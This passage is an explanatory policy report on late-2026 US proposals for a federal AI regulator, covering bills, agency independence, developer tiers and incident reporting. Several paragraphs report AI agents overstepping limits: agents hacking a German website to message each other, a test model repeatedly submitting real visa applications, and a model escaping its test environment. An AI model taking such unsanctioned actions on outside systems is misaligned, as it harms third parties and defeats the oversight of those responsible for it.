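# Proposals for a US federal AI oversight agency with public incident reporting

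## What has been proposed and what exists now

In the current US debate, a federal AI oversight agency means a government body with legal power over the companies building the most capable AI models, which would have to report to it when something goes seriously wrong. The United States has no such agency. As of early December 2026, it has a small testing centre in the Commerce Department, a two-month-old White House task force and a number of bills, none of which Congress has enacted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) counts three serious bills that would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, two of which had appeared that week.

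Incident reporting became a central part of the proposals partly because of how the public learned about the failures of 2026. In May, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software and the web) hacked into a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. The public learned of it in September. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites wire reporting that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet. No federal AI statute required them to tell anyone. California, New York and Illinois have enacted incident-reporting laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Members of Congress continue to dispute whether a federal law should add to those state laws or displace them, which lawyers call preemption.

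### Models, developers, incidents and near misses

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Legislators need a test that a company can apply before it knows what a new model can do, so several bills count the computation used in training. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616), an early example, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. The bill also defines a large data centre as one capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a facility would pass the threshold in about eleven and a half days.

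Besides meeting the computation requirement, a model covered by that text must be available to users in the United States and must either be broadly capable or be designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear or radioactive materials, or cyber operations. At least every two years, the commerce secretary would send Congress any changes the definition needed in light of what models could do. The clause is a hedge, since computing power is only a proxy for danger and the relation between the two changes as training methods improve.

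In the plain meaning of the term, a frontier developer is a company that trains such a model. S.5616 also covers anyone who fine-tunes a covered model (adjusts a finished model with further training), and it applies to a company as soon as the company takes steps to start a training run, before there is a model to inspect. Some of the 2026 bills add tiers that place the heaviest duties on the largest companies.

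The bills differ on what counts as an "incident", which in each one means whatever the text requires a developer to report. In October 2026, three federal agencies published a working vocabulary in voluntary guidance for developers. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains the guidance's main distinction, between ordinary cybersecurity incidents and control incidents. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, somebody attacks a computer system, while in a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and in doing so compromises the limits its operator had set. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an outsider tricked the model into misbehaving, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page, the guidance does not treat that as fundamentally a control incident.

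Hoefer recounts an example of this category that Anthropic disclosed in October. The company had told a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy would not load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's site and submitted it. It did this repeatedly in May and August, and the department received 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. The incident involved no hacking and arguably no damage, but the model had acted on a live government process without anyone asking it to.

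A near miss is an event that created a real risk of an incident but did not become one. If the same model had found the live form, begun to fill it in and then run out of time, the episode would probably count as a near miss. Safety engineers value near misses because they are more common than accidents and can expose the same weakness with less harm. They are also the easiest events for a company to keep to itself.

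### What a statute would add

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, as the Supreme Court stated in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). Deciding whether to create an AI agency therefore mostly means deciding which powers to write into law.

One is the power to make binding rules. The agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and issues a final rule. A company that disagrees must then either comply or persuade a court to strike the rule down. A developer can ignore even excellent guidance from a voluntary testing centre without consequence.

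Another is the power to demand information. In the visa case, an official without legal authority could ask Anthropic for the model's logs, but the company could decide which ones to send. An agency with subpoena and inspection powers could order the company to preserve all of them and hand them over, including any that made it look bad. This power matters more for AI than for many industries because most of the evidence is on the developer's own machines. Unlike a plane crash, which leaves wreckage, an agent that got past its limits inside a test environment may leave no trace that outsiders can see.

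Penalties make the other two enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the existing consumer protection regulator, can already act against a company that deceives its customers, but it has to prove the deception. Under a reporting statute, failing to report an incident would itself be an offence.

A White House task force has no legal right to any of this. It can coordinate the powers that departments already hold, and it has informal leverage over companies that want government contracts or goodwill. It also lasts only as long as a president wants it. In a close precedent, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, in October 2023 to order developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Congress had not passed a law requiring these reports, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

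There are also arguments against creating a new agency. A president can act within days, while a new agency needs money and staff before it can write its first rule. A regulator may also fail to use its legal powers because it is timid, lacks expertise or is close to the industry. And Congress could give the same powers to an existing body instead.

### From the 2023 hearing to the 2026 bills

The proposal entered mainstream politics on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke licences when necessary. That September, the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, published a framework that called for an independent oversight body to license developers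 of sophisticated general-purpose models. It also called for a public database of models and serious incidents involving them.

S.5616 put part of that into a bill. Mitt Romney, a Republican from Utah, introduced it on 19 December 2024 with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, led by a Senate-confirmed official. The office would have reviewed frontier models before their release, but only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A model that broke out of its limits and filed visa applications would have fit those categories poorly, if at all. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, two weeks after it was introduced.

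Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S.2938, which would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. The bill did not advance for a year. In September 2026, after agents had hacked into outside websites and several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned about the companies' products, the two senators pressed the leadership for a vote. In their letter, they wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

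In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, started from a concern for national uniformity. On 4 June 2026 they released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It included reporting duties and mandatory outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, and it would have preempted certain state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the preemption would last three years and that a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

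In July, the frontier-model part of the draft became a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), lists audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports among the duties, and still promises one national standard in place of a patchwork of state rules. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and sponsor of the bill, pointed to a model that had escaped its developer's test environment that same week and argued that such incidents should not be kept secret.

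Senators were meanwhile working on narrower proposals. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) describes the Virginia Democrat's Secure AI Development Act, which would require government testing of the most advanced models but leave incident reporting voluntary. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of four senators chose an existing regulator, the FTC, to enforce disclosure under their transparency bill. Warner also joined Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey in trying to force a vote on a bill for an AI safety board under the Commerce Department (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). Other senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to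 Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

These proposals made very little progress. Dozens of AI bills were pending in mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development* (Bullis, 2026). House committees had cleared eleven of them over the summer, but according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none had reached the House floor. One obstacle was resistance from political leaders. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. The other was preemption. Many Democrats regarded the FRONTIER Act as a nonstarter because it overrode state law, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in October in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

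The three newest texts, unlike the earlier ones, would not override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act no longer has Obernolte as a formal sponsor, though she has said the two are still talking. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November. In her announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the proposal a floor on which states may build. The draft text followed on 2 December in a Beyer release carried by Targeted News Service. A day later Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service also recorded. He had called in September for independent monitors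 inside AI companies, a case he makes in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

The table sets out the main proposals of 2025 and 2026 as they stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Date | Sponsors | Proposed body or mechanism | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938) | September 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Evaluation programme in the Department of Energy | Introduced; sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
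| Great American AI Act | 4 June 2026 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Compulsory third-party audits | Discussion draft |
| Secure AI Development Act | 21 July 2026 | Warner (D) | Government testing before deployment | Unveiled; not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 23 July 2026 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D), Franklin (R), Peters (D), Houchin (R), Subramanyam (D) | Independent audits under one national standard | Introduced; Trahan has since revised it |
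| Lieu–Moran "kill switch" bill | Pending by mid-September 2026 | Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Duty to build in a shut-off that a human can activate | Not enacted |
| Senate transparency bill | 24 September 2026 | Coons (D), Britt (R), Schatz (D), Lankford (R) | Enforcement by the existing FTC | Unveiled; not enacted |
| AI safety board bill | Pending by early October 2026 | Schatz (D), Warner (D), Kim (D) | Board under the Commerce Department | Sponsors tried to force a vote |
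| Revised FRONTIER Act | By 4 December 2026 | Trahan (D) | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Revised text; no formal Republican co-lead |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline 19 November, text 2 December 2026 | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | 3 December 2026 | Schiff (D) | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Introduced |

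### The present arrangement

The Commerce Department's testing centre began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been called CAISSI since 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes measurement standards and has no tradition of enforcement. The centre evaluates models by agreement with the companies that build them. The next section discusses how independent it is of those companies and of the White House, which bears directly on whether Congress should build on it.

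The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has sat above it since October 2026. Creating the Force was a change of direction for the administration, as the president had been calling the danger a hoax three weeks earlier. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to alert the government to breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued the voluntary guidance that defines control incidents and near misses. It also opens channels for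 sharing reports with the three agencies.

The federal government now demands immediate disclosure and has a vocabulary for describing what went wrong, with a process on the way. Hoefer reads this as a reporting system taking shape, which seems fair, but Congress has attached no penalty to ignoring the Force's demand. Anthropic reported the visa episode to the government voluntarily, before the demand existed, and a company with worse news and less willingness to share it would be a harder test of the arrangement.

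The Force has since gone further and given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues also describe approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach, which the MONITOR Act would turn into a formal licence. If they are right, the executive branch already exercises much of the control that the bills would authorise, but without the published standards and rights of appeal that a statute normally provides. That gives developers as well as safety advocates a reason to want legislation.

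Any such legislation will almost certainly have to wait for the next Congress. The current one ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it has not enacted will lapse, including the MONITOR Act, introduced a month earlier. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills and may well change them again. Democrats will control the next Congress, and Maria Cantwell of Washington is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Her October framework calls for constant oversight of frontier models by government and independent experts. Most legislation will still need 60 votes in the Senate, which means Republican support, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

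## Where the agency would sit and who would control it

Most of the bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, and some would build it out of CAISSI, the testing centre already there. The centre's experience in 2026 is therefore the best evidence of how much independence an office there is likely to have.

The administration hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, adds that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, said in the story that the staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

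A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House under a new plan. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months before that, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce.

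Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, but they broadly agree. Defenders argue that a centre close to the president would gain prominence and perhaps money. It needs the money, since its $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Critics fear that officials will soften or withhold findings to please the industry. Outsiders cannot check whether that has happened, because the centre no longer publishes the findings. No statute prevented any of these changes. The executive branch set up the centre and can transfer control of it.

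The proposals would change that to different degrees.

| Proposal | Who appoints and removes the head | Money and technical staff | Who could hold back a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Commerce secretary | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees; special pay for experts | The secretary, except that states may ask for copies |
| H.R. 9363 (June 2026) | Commerce secretary, through an under secretary | Funding for a centre within NIST | The under secretary or the secretary |
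| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Commerce secretary | No sum authorised; narrow power to charge fees | The secretary, except that states may ask for copies |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | President appoints with Senate consent; president removes | Commerce Department budget | The secretary or the president |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy secretary | Energy Department budget and laboratories | The energy secretary, or officials who classify it |
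| Secure AI Development Act | Board members elect their own chair | Staff of NIST and the National Security Agency | NIST's director, who controls the incident database |
| Commission on the nuclear model | President appoints with Senate consent; president can probably remove at will | Mostly fees from regulated companies; its own staff | A majority of commissioners |
| Industry-funded body on the FINRA model | Undecided | Industry, in the best-known version | The body itself or the agency above it |

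### Offices inside the Commerce Department

The Great American AI Act would have given the existing centre a basis in statute. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, it also authorised $100 million a year for three years, ten times the present budget, along with fees from large developers and from the private auditors the centre would license. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money each year.

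The draft also let the centre pay critical technical experts more than the federal pay scale allows. The scale's maximum is just under $200,000 a year, and frontier developers pay experienced researchers several times that. A regulator that cannot compete on pay at all will depend on recent graduates, on people willing to take a large pay cut for a few years, and on the companies' own explanations of their models.

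H.R. 9363, Representative Obernolte's bill, is a smaller version of the same idea. The House Science Committee advanced it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* lets the commerce secretary, acting through an under secretary, choose the director of the AI security centre. An earlier draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would have given the secretary 60 days to establish the centre. Putting the centre into law would stop a future secretary from simply abolishing it, but would do little to stop the kind of informal takeover the Associated Press described, because the director would still work for officials who work for the president.

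Obernolte and Trahan dropped the centre from their next bill. The July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill creates in one line of its definitions. This official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, set up a licensing system for private auditors and decide what counts as a substantial change to a model. The bill authorises no budget for the office and gives it no special hiring power. The Under Secretary would also have to find premises and recruit staff within those 180 days, in a field where the government already struggles to recruit.

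The July text also lets the commerce secretary appoint this under secretary without the presidential nomination and Senate vote that the department's other under secretaries need. This may have been a drafting accident, because the earlier bill gave most of the same duties to a centre director appointed by the secretary. Even so, a secretary could choose a loyal deputy and quickly replace that person, without a public hearing for either decision.

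Under the Constitution, Congress cannot let a department secretary appoint the head of an AI office without Senate confirmation and also make that official independent of the secretary. The president must nominate senior officers, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may let a department head appoint lesser officers, but someone more senior has to supervise their work. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court found that patent judges, whom the commerce secretary appoints, had too much unreviewable power for officials of their rank, and it gave the head of the patent office the power to overrule them. An AI under secretary appointed the same way would probably face the same objection if nobody could review their decisions.

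Trahan's revised bill would instead create an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. An assistant secretary ranks below an under secretary, so the office would have slightly less standing in the department. But senators could question the nominee in public and extract promises, such as publishing findings on a schedule. Confirmation would not stop a president from removing the official, but it would make a permanent replacement slower to install and easier for outsiders to notice.

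### The Energy Department and Warner's board

Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department for their evaluation programme. The department's main attraction is its laboratories, which have some of the world's largest supercomputers. Many of the laboratories' scientists hold security clearances and know how to handle nuclear and biological secrets. No other civilian department could start testing a model's knowledge of weapons design as quickly. The programme would answer to the energy secretary, whom the president appoints and can dismiss. Because the bill provides for classified testing, some of the most important findings might never reach the public, even if the secretary wanted to release them. The department's expertise is less suited to incidents like the visa applications that Anthropic's model filed.

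Warner's Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would create a board rather than a regulator. The commerce secretary would have 90 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST. The commerce and Treasury secretaries and the heads of NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would each choose at least one member. The commerce secretary would add outside experts, some of them from AI developers. Members would serve terms of up to three years, renewable once, and would elect their chair and vote on who fills vacant seats.

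The rules on secrecy weaken the board's apparent independence. Every member needs a security clearance, and the board must remove any member whom the secretary bars from classified information. The text sets no standard for that decision, so a secretary could easily force out a member whose views they disliked. The secretary could also close a meeting to the public because it touched on proprietary business information, as a discussion of an unreleased model almost always would.

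The board would have little to suppress, because its job is to work out how to recognise a dangerous model and to recommend good practice, and the section that creates it provides no budget. The operational work would go to the National Security Agency and NIST, whose heads the president can replace. Developers would give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights (the numbers that determine what it does), at least 21 days before release. NIST's director would decide which incidents belonged in a public database, after consulting the developer involved.

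### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves of an independent commission

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed a commission like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which sounds like the most independent of the proposed arrangements. Five commissioners run the NRC. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them for staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The NRC employs its own engineers, stations inspectors at every operating nuclear plant and recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. By statute, the president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office.

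That last protection used to make such bodies independent, because a commissioner could vote against the president's wishes and keep the job. It rested on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision about the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* explains that courts at first read the decision broadly, as covering boards whose work seemed partly legislative or judicial, and then narrowed it in more recent cases.

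In March 2025, Trump fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without accusing her of neglect or malfeasance. According to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the only reason she was given was that her staying on was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. She sued, and a lower court ruled the firing unlawful. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

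The Court's reasoning matters more for an AI commission than the result. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter* lists the powers that the majority treated as executive: filling in the details of a statute, enforcing rules through the agency's own hearings, and suing in federal court on behalf of the United States. Officials who hold such powers must be removable at will, and a useful AI regulator would need at least two of those powers. Slaughter had argued that Congress designed many agencies in reliance on the old rule. The Court answered that Congress could not rely on a power the Constitution had never given it.

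Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026) points out that dozens of agencies have similar clauses. The NRC makes rules, decides licensing cases and fines companies, so it would be hard to distinguish from the FTC. Trump had already dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without stating a cause. The ruling also affects the bipartisan Senate bill that would leave disclosure to the FTC, because the president can now dismiss at will the commissioners who would enforce it.

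The Court declined to define the outer bounds of executive power, said its holding did not address the Federal Reserve and put off the question of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). On the same day, it ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, could stay in office while lower courts heard her case, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported. An AI commission would not much resemble a central bank or a court. A body that only investigated incidents and published its findings, without making rules or bringing cases, might have a better argument for protecting its members from removal. No court has tested that argument since the ruling, and such a body could not compel a developer to fix anything.

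Unlike a single official, a commission would still need several people to agree before it acts, and a member who disagreed could publish a dissent explaining what the majority left out. But a president can now fire the dissenter and leave the seat empty. Trump removed both of the FTC's Democratic commissioners in March 2025. In her *Slaughter* dissent, Justice Sotomayor called the result "a license to act in defiance of those very laws" that a president must execute. Supporters of the ruling reply that voters have no way to punish a commissioner but can punish a president for a bad regulator.

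If Congress cannot protect the agency's officials from dismissal, it can still protect the agency's information. It can require publication by a fixed date, so that failing to publish would break the law, and it can fund the agency through fees. It could also require the agency to send copies of serious findings to the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and whose head the president cannot dismiss. These measures work for either an office in the Commerce Department or a commission, so the choice between them matters less than it did before June.

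### An industry-funded regulator

The administration also considered a very different model. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story of 20 July, described a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. It would create a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. The new body would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At the time of the story, the plan was with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and the president had not reviewed it.

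The companies had reason to like the idea, because a standing body with published tests would at least let them know what to expect. In June, government export controls had led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the interventions were excessive for the safety problems officials had found. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan that week, in which independent technical experts would review models and the industry would pay for the staff and computing power. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised his plan.

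Industry funding would solve the pay problem that every design inside the government faces. FINRA can hire at market rates because its members cover the cost. But the SEC has to approve its rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions, and in 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI version would need similar supervision to withstand a legal challenge. After *Slaughter*, that supervision would come from SEC commissioners whom the president can dismiss, so private status would not protect it from political pressure either.

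FINRA also regulates more than 3,000 firms, and no single one can threaten its budget. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers. If five companies funded a regulator equally, each would supply a fifth of its income, and the regulator would have to make cuts if one relocated or stopped training frontier models. Nuclear operators offer a more encouraging precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its own small membership and has a reputation for strictness. Each operator knew that another accident anywhere could close its own plants, and the NRC backed the institute with its power to shut plants down. But the institute keeps its plant evaluations confidential. FINRA, as a private corporation, isn't covered by FOIA, the federal public-records law, either, so Congress would have to write any public access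 to incident records into the new body's charter.

Bloomberg reported that the administration had not decided what the body would test, who would fund it or how the SEC would supervise AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still privately held. By October the White House had set up the Super Intelligence Force. None of the main bills adopts the FINRA model.

### The nuclear objection

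The NRC is also the usual cautionary example for critics of an AI regulator. They usually cite figures from Trump's May 2025 executive order on the commission. Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors that companies went on to complete, but only two of those authorised since had entered commercial operation by the time of the order. Critics argue that the NRC made nuclear power safe largely by preventing companies from building reactors, and that the country burned more coal as a result. Regulators have an incentive to be overcautious because people blame them for accidents but rarely for plants that were never built.

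Applied to AI, the argument is mainly about competition with China. When the Chinese company Moonshot released a model in July that rivalled more expensive American ones, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, blamed America for "tying itself in knots" with demands such as government approval of models. The comparison has some force because AI moves much faster than construction. The same executive order told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, but an AI model that waited that long for approval would be obsolete when it was released.

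Regulation was one of several causes of the nuclear industry's difficulties, and in the recent cases probably not the largest. Changing safety rules did raise costs for many plants in the 1970s. But growth in electricity demand also slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis and interest rates rose, and utilities began cancelling reactors years before Three Mile Island. In early 2012 the NRC licensed four large reactors, two in Georgia and two in South Carolina. The South Carolina owners abandoned theirs in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The Georgia pair opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, mainly because of design and construction problems.

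The objection also applies to only some of the AI proposals. A duty to report an incident afterwards does not delay a release, and Warner's 21 days of access would delay it by three weeks at most. The licence in Schiff's MONITOR Act is closer to the nuclear model and would need firm deadlines. The July text of the FRONTIER Act guards against the NRC's incentive in another way. It treats a developer's precautions as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, whereas the NRC's basic test of adequate protection excludes cost. The agency would therefore have to consider what the public loses when a useful model is not released. This makes excessive caution less likely, but a developer could also use an optimistic forecast of benefits to argue that its precautions are acceptable.

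### Capture by the industry

A regulator can also fail by growing too close to the companies it oversees, which political scientists call capture. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Frontier AI has most of the conditions that encourage capture. The companies are few and rich, they hold nearly all the evidence, and an official who impresses them can expect a well-paid job there.

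Putting the agency in Commerce may add to the danger, since the department exists largely to promote American business. Congress faced a similar problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and separated the two jobs in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation. Promotion and research eventually went to the Energy Department, which weakens the case for putting AI evaluations there to avoid Commerce. Commerce does also restrict business, through the export controls it administers.

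Warner's board shows how hard it is to keep an oversight body independent of the industry. The people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that build them, so excluding them would leave the board badly informed. Under the bill, they may join but are expected to disclose their financial ties and stay out of votes that would directly and materially benefit them or their employers. That wording would cover a vote on one company's model, but probably not a vote on a testing standard that suited all the developers equally, and most of what the board produced would be standards. Congress could reduce this risk and still draw on industry experts' knowledge by having them advise without voting.

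Keeping copies of the evidence outside the agency is a more promising defence because it also works against political pressure. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that a developer's annual audit report would go to the under secretary, the US attorney general and any state attorney general who opted in, with a redacted version for the public. The US attorney general serves the same president as the commerce secretary, so that copy adds little protection. The state copies matter more because a state attorney general from the other party would have no reason to help the administration hide an embarrassing audit.

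Employees are the other safeguard against a captured agency, because they can report what their companies conceal. The Great American AI Act would have protected workers and contractors at AI companies who lawfully reported violations of federal AI law, with reinstatement and double back pay for anyone the company punished. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the July bill, the FRONTIER Act, dropped this protection while creating a confidential channel through which any member of the public could report an incident. A company could therefore fire an engineer for using the channel to tell the under secretary what the company had left out.

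## Which developers it would cover and what it could order

The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets out in detail which companies it would cover. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists that text as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan released a summary of her revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The figures below for coverage, audits and emergency orders come from the July text, so anyone relying on them should check them against the newer one.

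### Three tiers of developer

The House of Representatives text defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Romney's 2024 bill and Biden's order. Any company that has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. It would have to publish a transparency report with each new model it releases and report serious incidents to the government.

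The bill's heavier duties depend on a company's revenue and its spending on AI development. The bill totals each over the previous 36 months, including affiliates' figures, and repeats the calculation every month. A company is a large developer only if it has both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department and regularly summarise the risks from models they use internally. Very large developers, with both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would have to hire a government-licensed evaluator as well.

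Three invented companies show how the tests work.

| | BigLab | QuietLab | LeanLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | 5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Revenue over 36 months | $9 billion | $20 million | $2 billion |
| AI spending over 36 months | $16 billion | $4 billion | $3 billion |
| Result | Very large developer | Frontier developer only | Not covered |

BigLab has every duty in the bill because its model meets the computing test and its revenue and spending both exceed the top thresholds.

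QuietLab also passes the computing test, and it has spent four times what the large tier requires. But its revenue is only $20 million, so it stays in the bottom tier. It would not have to write a safety framework or hire an auditor, and it would not appear in the public registry, which starts at the large tier, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out. If QuietLab kept its model in-house and used it for research, it would not have to produce a transparency report either, and the government might not learn about the model until something went wrong.

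This gap could matter for a company like Safe Superintelligence, which was founded in 2024 and planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent system. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts its value at $32 billion. The revenue test presumably exists to spare start-ups the cost of an audit, but a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford one. Congress could therefore drop the revenue test from the large tier with very little loss.

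LeanLab doesn't meet the first condition for coverage, so its revenue and spending don't matter. Suppose its engineers found a training method that needs only a fifth of the usual computation. Their model would then be about as capable as an ordinary one trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, but none of the bill, including the emergency powers, would apply to it.

The agency could not fix this by itself. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Yet the bill requires the official to consider improvements in training efficiency, which would usually be a reason to lower the computing threshold. One argument for the restriction is that it assures smaller companies that an official cannot extend the law to them without a vote in Congress. The power to raise the threshold is also useful, because cheaper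 computing will push some harmless models over any fixed line. An official who could move the threshold in either direction could respond to both cheaper computing and more efficient training.

The definition may also cover too much. It counts the original training run together with any later adjustment a developer makes to an existing model. Read literally, it would cover a start-up that spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a downloaded model that someone else had trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The start-up would then have to produce a transparency report when it released the result. The sponsors probably did not intend this, and a sentence in the definition could exclude such cases.

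### What the agency could order

The proposals differ more in the powers they would give a regulator than in their general aims. OpenAI and Anthropic have also proposed plans, which would give a regulator less power to stop a model than the bills would.

| Proposal | Main check on developers | What could stop a model | New or changed in November–December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
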